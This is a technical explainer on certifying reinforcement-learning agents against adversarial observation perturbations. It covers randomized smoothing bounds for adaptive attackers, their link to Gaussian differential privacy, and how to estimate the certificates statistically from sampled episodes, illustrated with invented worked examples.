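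Both steps can be plotted together, with the first noisy observation on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Without an attack, the points form a round cloud. A fixed attack moves the whole cloud without changing its shape. An adaptive attack moves different vertical strips of the cloud up or down by different amounts, so the result is no longer a shifted Gaussian. The classifier proof compares a Gaussian with a shifted copy of itself, so it does not apply to an adaptive attack.

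### A two-step game

An invented game, not taken from Kumar and colleagues, shows how much an attacker can gain by adapting. An agent crosses a ridge in two steps. The true observation is 0 at both steps and the smoothing noise has σ = 1, so without an attack the agent receives two independent standard normal numbers, η1 and η2. It takes the right-hand path if the first number is positive and the left-hand path if it is negative. It falls from the right-hand path if the second number is above 1, and from the left-hand path if the second number is below −1. The attacker has an episode budget of B = 1.

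A standard normal variable is above 1 with probability Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159, and below −1 with the same probability. So without an attack, the agent falls with probability about 0.159 whichever path it takes.

Suppose the attacker must choose in advance to add a to the first number and b to the second, with a² + b² ≤ 1. The agent then goes right with probability Φ(a), and the total probability of a fall is

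Φ(a)Φ(b − 1) + Φ(−a)Φ(−b − 1).

Spending the whole budget on the second step (a = 0, b = 1) raises the probability of a fall to 0.261. The probability rises to 0.5 on the right-hand path but drops to 0.023 on the left. The attacker does better by also using part of the budget to steer the agent to the right. The best choice is a ≈ 0.50 and b ≈ 0.87, which gives a probability of 0.69 × 0.447 + 0.31 × 0.031 ≈ 0.318.

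An adaptive attacker leaves the first number alone and watches which path the agent takes. The attacker then adds 1 to the second number if the agent goes right, or subtracts 1 if the agent goes left. On either path, half of the noise values now lead to a fall, so the probability of a fall is 0.50.

| Attacker | Added to first number | Added to second number | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
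| None | 0 | 0 | 0.159 |
| Fixed, all on the second step | 0 | 1 | 0.261 |
| Fixed, best split | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.318 |
| Adaptive | 0 | 1 after a right turn, −1 after a left turn | 0.500 |

The adaptive adversary has the same budget as the others and learns only the sign of η1, not its value, from the agent's choice of path. Even if it mistakes left for right one time in five, the probability of a fall is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.023 ≈ 0.40, which is still higher than for any fixed attack.

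In the plot of the two numbers, this attack moves the right half of the cloud up by 1 and the left half down by 1. The average position stays at zero, so no single shift describes the change. The worst case in the Neyman-Pearson lemma also changes. Under a fixed shift, the points whose likelihood grows by the largest factor lie on one side of a flat boundary, but under this attack they lie in two separate corners, at the top right and the bottom left, where the agent falls. Other attack strategies produce other regions, which Kumar and colleagues note can be very complicated, and a defender could not work through them one at a time.

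Adapting therefore makes attacks stronger and invalidates the proof behind the long-input argument, but this does not show that the formula is wrong. Applied to falls instead of wins, the formula gives a maximum probability of a fall under attack of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.159) + B/σ) = Φ(−1 + 1) = 0.50. The best fixed attack stays well below this limit, and the adaptive one reaches it exactly.

Some experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues tested their bounds with an adaptive attack, which calculates a perturbation for each observation during the episode, and the returns never fell below the bounds. But a weak attack would have produced the same result, and an attacker in a 500-step game has far more chances to react than one on the ridge. Kumar and colleagues supply the separate proof needed to show that no adaptive adversary can pass the limit.

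## Proving a reward bound against an attacker who adapts

Kumar and colleagues proved that the long-input formula survives against an adaptive adversary. Let p be the probability that the σ-randomized policy succeeds when nobody attacks, where success can mean winning a round or reaching any return that the defender has named beforehand. Then no adaptive adversary with an episode budget of B can push the probability of success below

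Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof shows that, in the worst case over all games, an attacker who reacts to everything that happens can do no more damage than one who adds B to a single coordinate of the first observation.

### Two systems that take turns

The proof splits the attacked episode into two systems. System A contains the game and the agent, including any old frames the agent keeps in memory. System B contains the attacker and the source of the noise. Each time step goes as follows.

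1. A passes B a record of the current state, the observation and the agent's previous action.
2. The attacker chooses a perturbation δᵢ, using this record and everything that A and B have exchanged so far.
3. B draws a fresh noise vector, adds it to δᵢ and passes the sum to A. This sum is the offset ηᵢ.
4. A adds the offset to the observation, the base policy picks an action, and the game moves on.

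After H steps, the transcript contains every record and every offset. A function h takes the transcript and outputs 1 for success and 0 for failure. When nobody attacks, the offsets are pure noise and h outputs 1 with probability p.

For one particular attacker, the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the worst possible success region, as it does for images, except that it now ranks whole transcripts by their relative likelihood under attack. The inner workings of the game drop out of this ranking. Given the same past, A responds in the same way whether or not an attacker is present, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio. Only the Gaussian noise remains, and the logarithm of the ratio is the sum over all steps of

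(2 δᵢ·ηᵢ − ‖δᵢ‖²) / 2σ²,

where δᵢ·ηᵢ means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products.

An adaptive attacker's δᵢ can depend on earlier offsets, so the worst region may not have a simple shape. The proof avoids describing this region by gradually replacing the attacker with simpler ones that are at least as dangerous in the worst case.

### Reducing every attacker to one push

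For any attacker who chooses perturbations at random, there is a deterministic attacker who does at least as much harm and whose perturbation at each step depends only on the history so far. Given that history, the deterministic attacker always takes one of the random attacker's possible perturbations that gives the success region the lowest probability.

Next, the attacker loses nothing by using the whole budget. With everything in the episode fixed except the last noise vector, the worst success region for the last perturbation is one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that perturbation. A longer perturbation in the same direction moves the noise distribution further across the boundary and leaves less of it in the success region. So the proof lengthens the last perturbation until the squared sizes add up to exactly B² for every history.

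The main step merges the last two perturbations into one. The noise has the same distribution in every direction, so rotating the last perturbation and its boundary together changes no probability. The proof rotates the perturbation to point along the first coordinate, which leaves only its size to determine. That size is whatever remains of the budget after the attacker chooses the perturbation at step H − 1, so it is fixed before system B draws the noise for that step. Without the rotation, the final perturbation could still depend on that noise.

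So once the history up to the choice at step H − 1 is fixed, the last two perturbations are both constant vectors. As with an image classifier, only their combined length matters, so the worst case is the same with a single perturbation of that length at step H − 1 and none at step H. For example, perturbations of size 0.3 and 0.4 become one of size √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

The merged perturbation is now the last one, and its size is again all of the remaining budget, so we can merge it with the one before by the same argument. Suppose that on one path through a four-step episode, the attacker's perturbations have sizes 0.5B, 0.5B, 0.1B and 0.7B. As we merge backwards from the last step, the size of the merged perturbation grows from 0.7B to 0.71B, then to 0.87B and finally to B. The attacker may divide the budget differently on another path, but the merged perturbation still reaches size B.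 The result is a single perturbation of length B in the first coordinate of the first step.

Kumar and colleagues call this result the adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma. The worst success region consists of all transcripts in which the first coordinate of the first offset is below a threshold. Without an attack, this coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the threshold must be σΦ⁻¹(p) for the region to have probability p. The attack adds B to the coordinate, which lowers the probability of being below the threshold to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

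The proof shows only that no game can be worse for the defender than a very simple one in which a single number decides the outcome. It doesn't show how to attack the original game, because each merger changes both the attack and the success region, so the resulting game is different. In Pong, for example, putting the whole budget into one pixel of the first frame would probably achieve nothing.

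The theorem also gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. If an event has probability q without an attack, its probability under attack is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + B/σ). This holds for any event determined by the transcript, such as a collision or a return below some value.

### How fast the guarantee falls

| Success without an attack (p) | Guaranteed at B = σ | Guaranteed at B = 2σ | Guaranteed at B = 3σ |
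|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.740 | 0.361 | 0.088 |
| 0.99 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.250 |

High reliability without an attack raises the guarantee considerably. At B = 2σ, an agent that fails in 1% of unattacked episodes has a guarantee of 63%, while one that fails in 5% has a guarantee of only 36%. But even large reductions in the failure rate extend the guarantee only to moderately larger attacks. It stays above one half up to B = 1.64σ for p = 0.95, 2.33σ for p = 0.99 and 3.09σ for p = 0.999, so cutting the failure rate from 5% to 0.1% less than doubles that budget. To certify against much larger attacks, the defender has to raise σ, which usually lowers p. The defender also has to estimate p from sampled episodes, and a cautious estimate gives a lower guarantee.

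The formula contains neither the number of pixels nor the number of steps. The theorem also fills a gap in the work of Wu and colleagues, whose long-input argument covered only perturbations fixed in advance. Substituting B = ε√H gives the same Φ formula for a per-step budget, and the proof now covers adaptive attackers.

### A game that attains the bound

Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the attacker reaches the bound, which shows that the formula cannot be improved. The agent receives an observation with noise added. If the first coordinate is at most σΦ⁻¹(p) above its true value, the agent takes an action that earns the reward, and otherwise it takes one that earns nothing. Without an attack, it earns the reward with probability p. An attacker who adds B to the first coordinate cuts this to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). With p = 0.95 and B = σ, the threshold is 1.645σ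 above the coordinate's mean before the attack and 0.645σ above it afterwards, so the agent under attack succeeds 74% of the time.

The certificate is therefore tight, meaning nobody can prove a better bound from p, B and σ alone, though someone who knows more about the game may be able to. Suppose the agent in a different one-step game succeeds when its number lies within 1.96σ of zero. Without an attack, it again succeeds 95% of the time. An attacker with B = σ does best by pushing the number in one direction. This brings one edge closer but moves the other further away, and the agent still succeeds 83% of the time, well above the guaranteed 74%.

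The gap remains even if attacks have no effect. An agent that ignores the screen and plays a memorised sequence of buttons might win 95% of its games and lose the rest because of random events in the game. No observation perturbation can hurt it, yet the bound at B = σ is still 74%. The formula uses only the failure rate, so the bound must hold even if every failure was a near miss caused by the noise. Kumar and colleagues used a version of the Atari games that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, because otherwise an agent could win with a memorised sequence.

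The bound's looseness matters most in long games made up of separate rounds. In the worst-case game, one perturbation can affect all later rewards. But in a full game of Pong to 21 goals, a player who misses the ball concedes one goal, and only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over to the next round. Kumar and colleagues give this as the reason their certificate for the full game was vacuous. Moreover, an attacker who uses an amount b in each of 25 rounds needs an episode budget of 5b. To keep B/σ at its single-round value, the defender would need five times as much noise in every frame, but a longer match does not make the agent any better at handling noise.

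### A shorter proof

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a proof that needs no merging. The proof is for noise added to an agent's proposed actions, but the argument also applies to noise added to its observations.

Imagine that the attacker watches an episode without interfering and writes down, at each step, the perturbation δᵢ that it would have added. The offsets are then pure noise. Combine them into one number for the whole episode,

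M = (δ₁·η₁ + δ₂·η₂ + … + δ_H·η_H) / σB.

Suppose for now that the squared sizes of the perturbations always sum to B². The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then (B/σ)M − B²/(2σ²). Since B and σ are fixed, this increases with M, so ranking transcripts by likelihood ratio is the same as ranking them by M.

If the perturbations were constants, M would be a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers whose squared weights add up to 1 after rescaling, and would therefore follow a standard normal distribution. It follows exactly the same distribution when the attacker adapts. To see this, pick any number λ and consider, for each step, the factor

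exp(λ δᵢ·ηᵢ/σB − λ²‖δᵢ‖²/2B²).

Given the past, δᵢ is a constant vector and ηᵢ is fresh Gaussian noise, so the factor has a mean of 1 whichever δᵢ the attacker chooses. We can average over the last step first and work backwards, so the product of all H factors also has a mean of 1. Because the squared sizes sum to B² on every path, this product equals exp(λM − λ²/2). The mean of exp(λM) is therefore exp(λ²/2) for every λ, which is true only if M has a standard normal distribution.

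When the attacker interferes, M still has a standard deviation of 1, but its mean rises to B/σ. The worst success region is the set of transcripts with M below Φ⁻¹(p), and its probability under attack is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The attacker may leave part of the budget unused. To handle this case, Khilji and colleagues add an imaginary step after the episode ends, in which the attacker uses the remainder to perturb a random number that nothing depends on. The total used is then exactly B², and the probability of success does not change.

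This also explains why the adaptive attacker on the two-step ridge reaches the limit of 0.50. In that game, M equals the second noise number after a right turn and the negative of that number after a left turn. The agent falls exactly when M is above 1, so the two separate corners of the plot correspond to the single interval M > 1.

### What the proof relies on

The budget must hold on every possible path, not just on average. In the one-step game with p = 0.999, the theorem guarantees a success rate of 98.2% for B = σ. Now suppose the attacker perturbs only a random tenth of episodes, each with a perturbation of size √10σ ≈ 3.16σ. The average squared size is still σ², but the agent succeeds in only 47% of attacked episodes and 94.6% of all episodes, which is below the guarantee. A defender who measures the average strength of past attacks therefore cannot use that average as B.

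The attacker must also choose each perturbation without seeing the current noise. In the game where the agent succeeds within 1.96σ of zero, an attacker who could see the noise would always push the number away from zero. With a budget of σ, this would cut the success rate to 66%, below the guaranteed 74%. If the noise came from a software random-number generator with a guessable seed, an attacker could compute the next noise vector in advance.

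The noise must be Gaussian, with the same standard deviation in every coordinate, and fresh at each step. If the defender reused one noise vector throughout an episode, the attacker could gradually infer it from the agent's actions. Old frames can stay in memory with their original noise, because system A stores them and each new frame still receives new noise. The attacker must also influence the episode only through the perturbations. An attacker who can move the ball, or change the rules by which it moves, alters system A, and the game's probabilities no longer cancel in the likelihood ratio.

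The proof does not need the Markov property, so the next state may depend on the whole history. The proof also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, when the game is random, and when the actions are continuous, although continuous actions rule out chaining. The defender only needs to be able to run episodes, and does not have to analyse the policy or know the rules of the game. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the policy and the rules in full.

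### The same result in differential privacy

Researchers arrived at the same mathematics in differential privacy, a standard for answering questions about a data set without revealing much about any person in it. A curator adds noise to each answer so that an analyst can hardly tell whether a particular person's record is present. The analyst may choose each question after reading the earlier answers, much as an adaptive adversary chooses each perturbation after seeing earlier events. Detecting whether the record is present corresponds to detecting whether an episode was attacked.

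In the Gaussian version, an answer has privacy parameter μ if telling the two data sets apart from the answer is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. A perturbation of length b under smoothing noise σ gives μ = b/σ. Several answers together have parameter √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …), which comes to B/σ for an episode with budget B. Nothing the game does with the offsets afterwards can make the two cases easier to tell apart, so the theorem of Kumar and colleagues follows.

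This argument does not cover every adaptive attacker. The combination rule in Dong, Roth and Su (2019), *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, lets the analyst choose each question based on earlier answers but requires its privacy parameter to be fixed beforehand. An attacker may therefore choose the direction of each perturbation based on the past, but the sizes must be fixed in advance. The rule covers the attacker on the ridge, who always uses a perturbation of size 0 at the first step and size 1 at the second. It also suffices for a per-step budget, because the defender can assume a perturbation of the full size ε at every step. It does not cover an attacker in Pong who has a budget for the whole episode and saves it until the paddle is out of place.

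Rogers, Roth and colleagues were the first to study privacy parameters that the analyst chooses during the analysis, in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). They defined a privacy filter, a rule that stops the questions before the total exceeds a budget set at the start, and found this case much more delicate than the one with fixed parameters. For Gaussian privacy, Smith and Thakurta proved in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) that choosing the parameters adaptively does not weaken the guarantee, as long as their squares never sum to more than the squared budget. Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela proved the same result independently at about the same time, in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022).

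Smith and Thakurta show that the whole exchange can be simulated from a single random number that depends on the data set. With the budget rescaled to 1, let W be a normal number with standard deviation 1 and mean 0 or 1, depending on which data set is in use. Suppose the analyst asks two questions, and the choice of data set shifts the mean answer by 0.6 for the first and 0.8 for the second. A simulator draws an independent Gaussian number U with mean 0 and variance 0.64, and answers first 0.6W + U and then 0.8W − 0.75U. These answers are independent, each has a standard deviation of 1, and their means are either both 0 or 0.6 and 0.8, as in the real exchange. The simulator doesn't need to know the second shift until it gives the second answer, so the analyst may choose that shift after seeing the first answer. Since only W depends on the data set, the exchange cannot reveal more about the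 data set than W does.

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) brought adaptive composition into smoothing, but its attacker makes one fixed perturbation to an image, and the defender adapts. In the main example, the defender adds noise to the image, uses the result to find the relevant part, masks the rest, and then adds fresh noise to the masked image. The noise levels σ₁, σ₂, … of these noisy views are set in advance, and together the views certify as much as a single view with noise 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …). For example, two views with noise √2·σ each count as one with noise σ. The paper leaves noise levels chosen along the way to future work, so its theorem does not yield the bound for agents, where the attacker decides during the episode how large to make each perturbation.

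In *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that adaptation leaves the guarantee unchanged only for Gaussian noise and a few other cases. With Gaussian noise, all questions can be ranked on a single scale by how much they reveal, so the remaining budget determines what an analyst can still do. With other kinds of noise, two questions may each reveal more than the other in some respect. Each might fit into the remaining budget on its own, but an analyst who picks between them after seeing an earlier answer can learn more than the budget allows. They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, exact accounting is safe for every budget only if all combinations of the permitted questions can be ranked on one scale. A defender who replaces Gaussian noise with another kind therefore cannot assume that a bound for fixed perturbations will also hold against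 an adaptive adversary.

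## Computing the bound from sampled episodes

To use Kumar and colleagues' theorem, the defender has to estimate p, the probability of success without an attack, by playing episodes. The computation has four steps.

1. Fix the base policy, the smoothing noise σ, the episode budget B, the confidence level, the number of episodes m and the definition of success.
2. Play m episodes with the σ-randomized policy and no attacker. Draw a new starting position and new noise for each episode, and record the return.
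3. From the returns, work out a lower limit for p that holds at the chosen confidence level.
4. Put this limit into Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The defender can compute the certificate without simulating an attack, though simulated attacks can show the gap between the bound and what known attackers achieve. Almost all the difficulty is in step 3, where the right method depends on what kind of return the game gives.

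### Win-or-lose games

Suppose an agent wins 9,700 out of 10,000 games of one-round Pong (an invented result). Its observed win rate is 0.97, but its true win probability p could be slightly lower if it was lucky. The Clopper-Pearson method finds the value of p at which the probability of 9,700 or more wins is 5%. This value, about 0.967, is the lower limit on p at 95% confidence.

Since Φ⁻¹(0.967) ≈ 1.84, the agent wins at least Φ(0.84) ≈ 80% of rounds under any attack with B = σ, and at least Φ(−0.16) ≈ 44% with B = 2σ. If the defender knew that p was exactly 0.97, the two figures would be 81% and 45%, so the uncertainty from sampling lowers the guarantees only slightly here. With 970 wins in 1,000 rounds, the guarantees would be lower, at 77% and 40%.

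Hoeffding's inequality, which Wu and colleagues use for Q-values, would also work, but it gives only 77% and 39% from the full 10,000 rounds. It subtracts the same margin whatever the win rate, although the results of an agent that nearly always wins vary much less than those of an agent that wins half the time. A tight limit matters because the theorem is very sensitive to small changes in p when p is close to 1. Even Clopper-Pearson is slightly too cautious, because the number of wins is always a whole number. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes a randomized version that removes the excess caution.

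The defender can use the same episodes to compute the guarantee for any number of budgets B. Only the limit on p can be wrong, so if it is correct, the guarantees for all values of B are correct. The defender can't reuse these episodes for a different σ, because changing the noise changes the policy.

### Graded returns

In many games the return can take more than two values. The theorem still applies to any single threshold, such as "the return is at least 10", but a bound on the mean depends on all the thresholds at once. If the defender computed a separate 95% limit for each threshold, many could be false.

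The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality solves this. Write F(x) for the probability that the return is x or less when nobody attacks, and F_m(x) for the share of the m sampled returns that are x or less. With probability at least 1 − α, the two differ by no more than

√(ln(2/α)/(2m))

at every x simultaneously. For 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.0136. The defender adds it to F_m(x) to get an upper limit F̄(x), capped at 1. By the theorem, the probability of a return of x or less under attack is then at most

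Φ(Φ⁻¹(F̄(x)) + B/σ).

Doing this for every x gives a pessimistic version of the whole distribution. The last step is to compute its mean, using the fact that any random return X with distribution F satisfies

E[X] = ∫₀^∞ (1 − F(x)) dx − ∫₋∞^0 F(x) dx.

If returns are whole numbers from 0 upwards, the expected return is the probability of scoring at least 1, plus the probability of scoring at least 2, and so on.

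In an invented game with scores from 0 to 3, an agent plays 10,000 episodes and scores 0 in 1% of them, 1 in 4%, 2 in 25% and 3 in 70%, for a mean of 2.64. It therefore scores at least 1 in 99% of episodes, at least 2 in 95% and 3 in 70%. Subtracting the margin from these fractions leaves 0.9764, 0.9364 and 0.6864. At B = σ, the theorem lowers them to 0.838, 0.700 and 0.304, which sum to a certified mean of 1.84.

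More simply, the defender could divide the mean by 3 to get a number between 0 and 1, subtract a Hoeffding margin, treat the result as a probability and apply the theorem once. This is valid but gives only 1.64. The function Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) curves upwards in p, so shifting several probabilities and averaging the results always gives at least as much as shifting their average. Only a difference in sampling margins could reverse the order. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), an earlier paper by Kumar, Levine and Feizi with Tom Goldstein, introduced the method that uses the whole distribution, applying it to the confidence scores of image classifiers. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the mean-only certificate was mostly lower than the whole-distribution one, even when computed without a sampling margin. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), a later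 paper on training agents for larger certificates, also integrates over return thresholds to bound the mean.

The bound on the mean return requires a known minimum return. The upper limit F̄ never falls below 0.0136, so up to 1.36% of unattacked episodes could have returns lower than any in the sample. If the minimum possible return is 0, these episodes can lower the bound only by a limited amount. But if returns could be arbitrarily low, for example because a robot could break something of unlimited value, no finite number of episodes would give any bound on the mean.

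### Certifying the reward of each step

In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns one point for each step that the pole stays up, for at most 200 steps. The reward at each step is therefore 0 or 1. Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem to each of the 200 rewards separately and add up the guarantees. The sum is a valid bound because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. To keep the total error at 5%, they use a Clopper-Pearson limit with an error of 5%/200 = 0.025% at each step.

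The agent earns the point at step t only if the pole has stayed up until then, so earning a reward at step t is the same event as a return of at least t. The shortcut therefore bounds the same distribution as the DKW method but uses different statistics, and Kumar and colleagues found that it gave slightly better certificates. Suppose the pole is still up at some step in 9,950 of 10,000 episodes. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.8% with the strict Clopper-Pearson limit and 1.9% with DKW. At B = σ, the guaranteed chance of earning that point is then 92% with Clopper-Pearson and 86% with DKW. For steps that the agent reaches only about half the time, DKW gives the tighter bound, because the strict Clopper-Pearson margin grows to about 0.017 while the DKW margin stays at 0.0136.

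Working step by step has another advantage if the attacker has a per-step budget ε. The reward at step t can depend only on the first t perturbations, whose combined size is at most ε√t. The defender can therefore use ε√t in place of ε√H, which halves the attacker's effective budget at step 50 of a 200-step episode.

The shortcut is also valid in games where a 0-or-1 reward at one step gives no information about earlier rewards. It is pessimistic there because it lets the attacker use the full budget against each reward separately.

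### Frames that stay in memory

When an agent receives a stack of several frames at each step, Kumar and colleagues add noise to each frame once, when it is new, and the frame keeps that noise until it leaves the stack. They assume the attacker also perturbs each frame only when it is new. The "observation" in the theorem is therefore only the new frame, and the certificate does not cover an attacker who can change frames already in the stack.

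The noise must be added to each frame before the frames are stacked. An easy mistake is to stack clean frames first and add fresh noise to the whole stack at each step. In Pong, a perturbation to one new frame then reaches the network four times, each time under different noise. Four copies of a perturbation of size b have a combined size of √4·b = 2b, so the guarantee against a camera attacker with budget B is only the one the theorem gives for 2B. A program that still used B in the bound would report a guarantee of 80% at B = σ in the Pong example, when the theorem supports only 44%.

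Adding fresh noise to the whole stack of frames is valid if the defender also measures the attacker's budget over the whole stack. Wu and colleagues add fresh noise to the network's complete input at each step and limit the attacker's change to that complete input. Their guarantee therefore covers an attacker who rewrites old frames, but a repeated perturbation counts against the budget each time it appears.

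### The two bounds of CROP-GRE

Wu and colleagues' method for certifying returns, CROP-GRE, computes two bounds from the same m noisy, unattacked episodes. Both bounds apply to an attacker with a budget of ε per step over H steps.

The mean bound is

J_E = (average return) − (Jmax − Jmin) · √(2/π) · ε√H/σ,

where Jmin and Jmax are the lowest and highest possible returns. The defender also subtracts a Hoeffding margin for sampling. Wu and colleagues take Jmin and Jmax from the rules of the game, which may allow returns far outside anything the agent achieves, and they describe the bound as too loose for practical use.

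The percentile bound fixes a percentage p, such as 50% for the median, and computes

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

The p′-th percentile of the return without an attack is then a lower bound for the p-th percentile under attack. For example, when ε√H = σ, the median (p = 50%) corresponds to p′ = 15.9%. So if 84.1% of unattacked episodes score at least 2, the median score under attack is at least 2.

This follows a technique for object detectors, networks that draw boxes around things in a picture. In *Detection as Regression* (2020), Chiang, Curry and colleagues replaced the mean of the noisy outputs with a percentile because a few extreme outputs can distort a mean and a bound on the mean requires known limits on the output. With a percentile, the bound is also always a return that the agent achieved in some episode, such as a whole number of points.

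To allow for sampling error, the defender sorts the m returns from lowest to highest and reports the k-th, where k is the largest number with

∑ᵢ₌₀^(k−1) C(m, i) (p′)ⁱ (1 − p′)^(m−i) ≤ α.

The left side is the probability that fewer than k of the m returns fall in the lowest fraction p′ of the distribution. With 10,000 episodes and α = 0.05, the certified median is about the 1,526th lowest return at ε√H = σ, about the 203rd lowest at 2σ and the 8th lowest at 3σ. In the invented game with scores from 0 to 3, where the median without an attack is 3, the certified medians for the same three values of ε√H are 2, 1 and 0.

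### Extending both bounds to adaptive attackers

As published, neither bound covers an adaptive attacker. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues extends both, and the defender can keep the same episodes.

The percentile formula does not change at all. Let v be the p′-th percentile of the return without an attack, so the return is below v with probability at most p′. By the upper-bound form of the theorem, an adaptive attacker with B = ε√H can raise this probability to at most

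Φ(Φ⁻¹(p′) + ε√H/σ) = p.

The return under attack is below v with probability at most p, so its p-th percentile is at least v. The percentile bounds that Wu and colleagues published therefore hold against adaptive attackers without modification.

The mean bound gets better. Rescale the return to lie between 0 and 1, so that its mean, u, can play the part of a probability, as the rescaled Q-values did for single actions. The theorem covers random outcomes, so no adaptive attacker can push the rescaled mean below Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − B/σ). Whatever u is, the drop is at most 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1, which never exceeds B/(σ√(2π)). In terms of the original return,

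mean under attack ≥ (average return) − (Jmax − Jmin) · ε√H/(σ√(2π)),

again minus the sampling margin. The constant 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 is half the published √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

The published proof is loose because it allows returns to lie up to a full range above or below zero. Adding a constant to all returns doesn't change how far an attacker can lower the mean, so the proof could measure returns from the midpoint of their range, and none would be more than half the range away. The same correction applies to the direct bound on smoothed Q-values that Wu and colleagues prove for single actions. In the earlier example with rescaled values of 0.70 and 0.55, it raises the radius from 0.094σ to 0.188σ, close to the 0.199σ from the formula with Φ⁻¹.

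The table compares four valid bounds on the mean for the invented game, all from the same 10,000 episodes.

| Method | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bound of CROP-GRE as published | 0.21 | vacuous |
| Same bound with half the constant | 1.41 | 0.21 |
| Theorem applied once to the rescaled mean | 1.64 | 0.57 |
| DKW limits, then theorem at each threshold | 1.84 | 0.88 |

The published mean bound becomes vacuous by B = 1.25σ, even for an agent with a perfect score. A defender who has stored the individual returns has no reason to use any row except the last.

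### How the sample size limits the budget

An agent that wins all 10,000 sampled episodes might still lose one episode in several thousand. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit on its win probability is 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.9997, and Φ⁻¹(0.9997) ≈ 3.43. So with 10,000 episodes, no agent can be guaranteed a win probability above one half for a perturbation budget above 3.43σ.

The percentile bound runs into the same limit in a different form. As ε grows, p′ shrinks, until even the lowest of the m returns is not a safe estimate of the p′-th percentile. This happens when (1 − p′)^m exceeds α, and CROP-GRE then gives no bound. For the median with 10,000 episodes, the largest certifiable ε is

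3.43σ/√H,

or about 0.15σ for H = 500. A defender who knows the minimum return can still report that, but it would be vacuous.

Increasing the number of episodes from 10,000 to a million raises the factor from 3.43 to 4.53, which extends the certifiable ε by only about a third. Choosing a higher percentile also extends ε but weakens the claim. With 10,000 episodes, the factor for the 90th percentile is 4.71, but the bound is then a minimum score for only the best tenth of episodes under attack.

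Near this limit, the defender should evaluate the binomial sum exactly, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Wu and colleagues instead use a normal approximation, which is accurate when p′m is large. For k = 1, a defender who uses the approximation without a continuity correction would accept values of p′ for which the true error is about 6.7%, instead of the stated 5%.

### Common errors

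Choosing σ with the same episodes used for certification is probably the easiest mistake to make. Wu and colleagues recommend comparing the certified bounds for several values of σ and choosing the value with the highest bound at the expected ε. This is a sensible way to choose σ, but the highest bound is more likely than the others to be too high by chance. In their experiments, they draw σ from a list of twelve values. If a defender tests all twelve at 95% confidence with independent episodes, the chance that at least one confidence limit is false can reach 46%.

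To avoid this problem, the defender can choose σ first and then play fresh episodes for the certificate, or divide α by 12. In the Pong example, dividing α lowers the guarantee at B = σ only from 79.9% to 79.2%, so the correction is worth making. Choosing between trained agents requires the same precaution. For Freeway, Kumar and colleagues trained five agents at each noise level and used validation runs to pick the best.

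A related mistake is to keep running episodes until the bound reaches a target, because all the limits described so far assume that the defender set the number of episodes in advance. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* recommends confidence sequences for this situation. Their limits hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the defender may look at the results after each episode and stop at any time.

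In a percentile curve over many values of ε, each ε has its own p′ and k, so the 5% error probability applies to each point separately. To make the whole curve hold with 95% confidence, a defender can compute the percentiles from the DKW limits. At ε√H = σ, this lowers the certified median from the 1,526th lowest return to about the 1,451st.

The bound also requires independent episodes. If a program resets its random-number generator to the same seed before each episode, it may repeat one winning episode 10,000 times and report 10,000 wins. Reusing a short list of noise vectors causes a milder form of the same problem, because the sample contains much less information than the same number of independent episodes would.

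Readers may confuse the episode budget B with the per-step budget ε. Over 500 steps, B = σ corresponds to ε = σ/√500 ≈ 0.045σ, so a reader who mistakes a guarantee for B = σ for a per-step guarantee overstates the attacker's permitted strength by a factor of about 22. Converting from ε to B requires the longest possible episode length, not the typical length without an attack, because an attacker may be able to prolong the game and perturb more frames.

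### Running times

Kumar and colleagues report times per episode on a single NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card. A round of Pong took between 0.38 and 0.46 seconds, so 10,000 rounds take a little over an hour. Training the agent took 11.1 hours. Freeway episodes, which they cut off after 250 steps, took 1.36 seconds each, or 3.8 hours for 10,000. For the full game of Pong, 10,000 episodes take between 10.6 and 12.9 hours, and Cartpole needs at most about half an hour. Wu and colleagues report that most of their CROP-GRE runs, with 10,000 episodes of 500 steps, finished within three hours.

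Computing the bound requires one set of sampled episodes for each agent and noise level. A simulator can play thousands of episodes quickly, but a robot that needs a minute per episode would have to run continuously for about a week to complete 10,000.

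## Searching every trajectory an attacker could cause

Bounds on the mean or a percentile allow some very bad episodes. An agent with a certified median of 2 could still score 0 in almost half of its episodes. CROP-LoRE, a third method from Wu and colleagues, gives a lower bound on the return of every attacked episode. It searches the tree of paths that makes chaining action certificates take so much computation. Wherever an attacker could change an action, the search plays out each possible continuation, and the lowest return found is the bound. The bound applies to the locally smoothed policy under a per-step budget ε, in a deterministic environment and from one given starting state.

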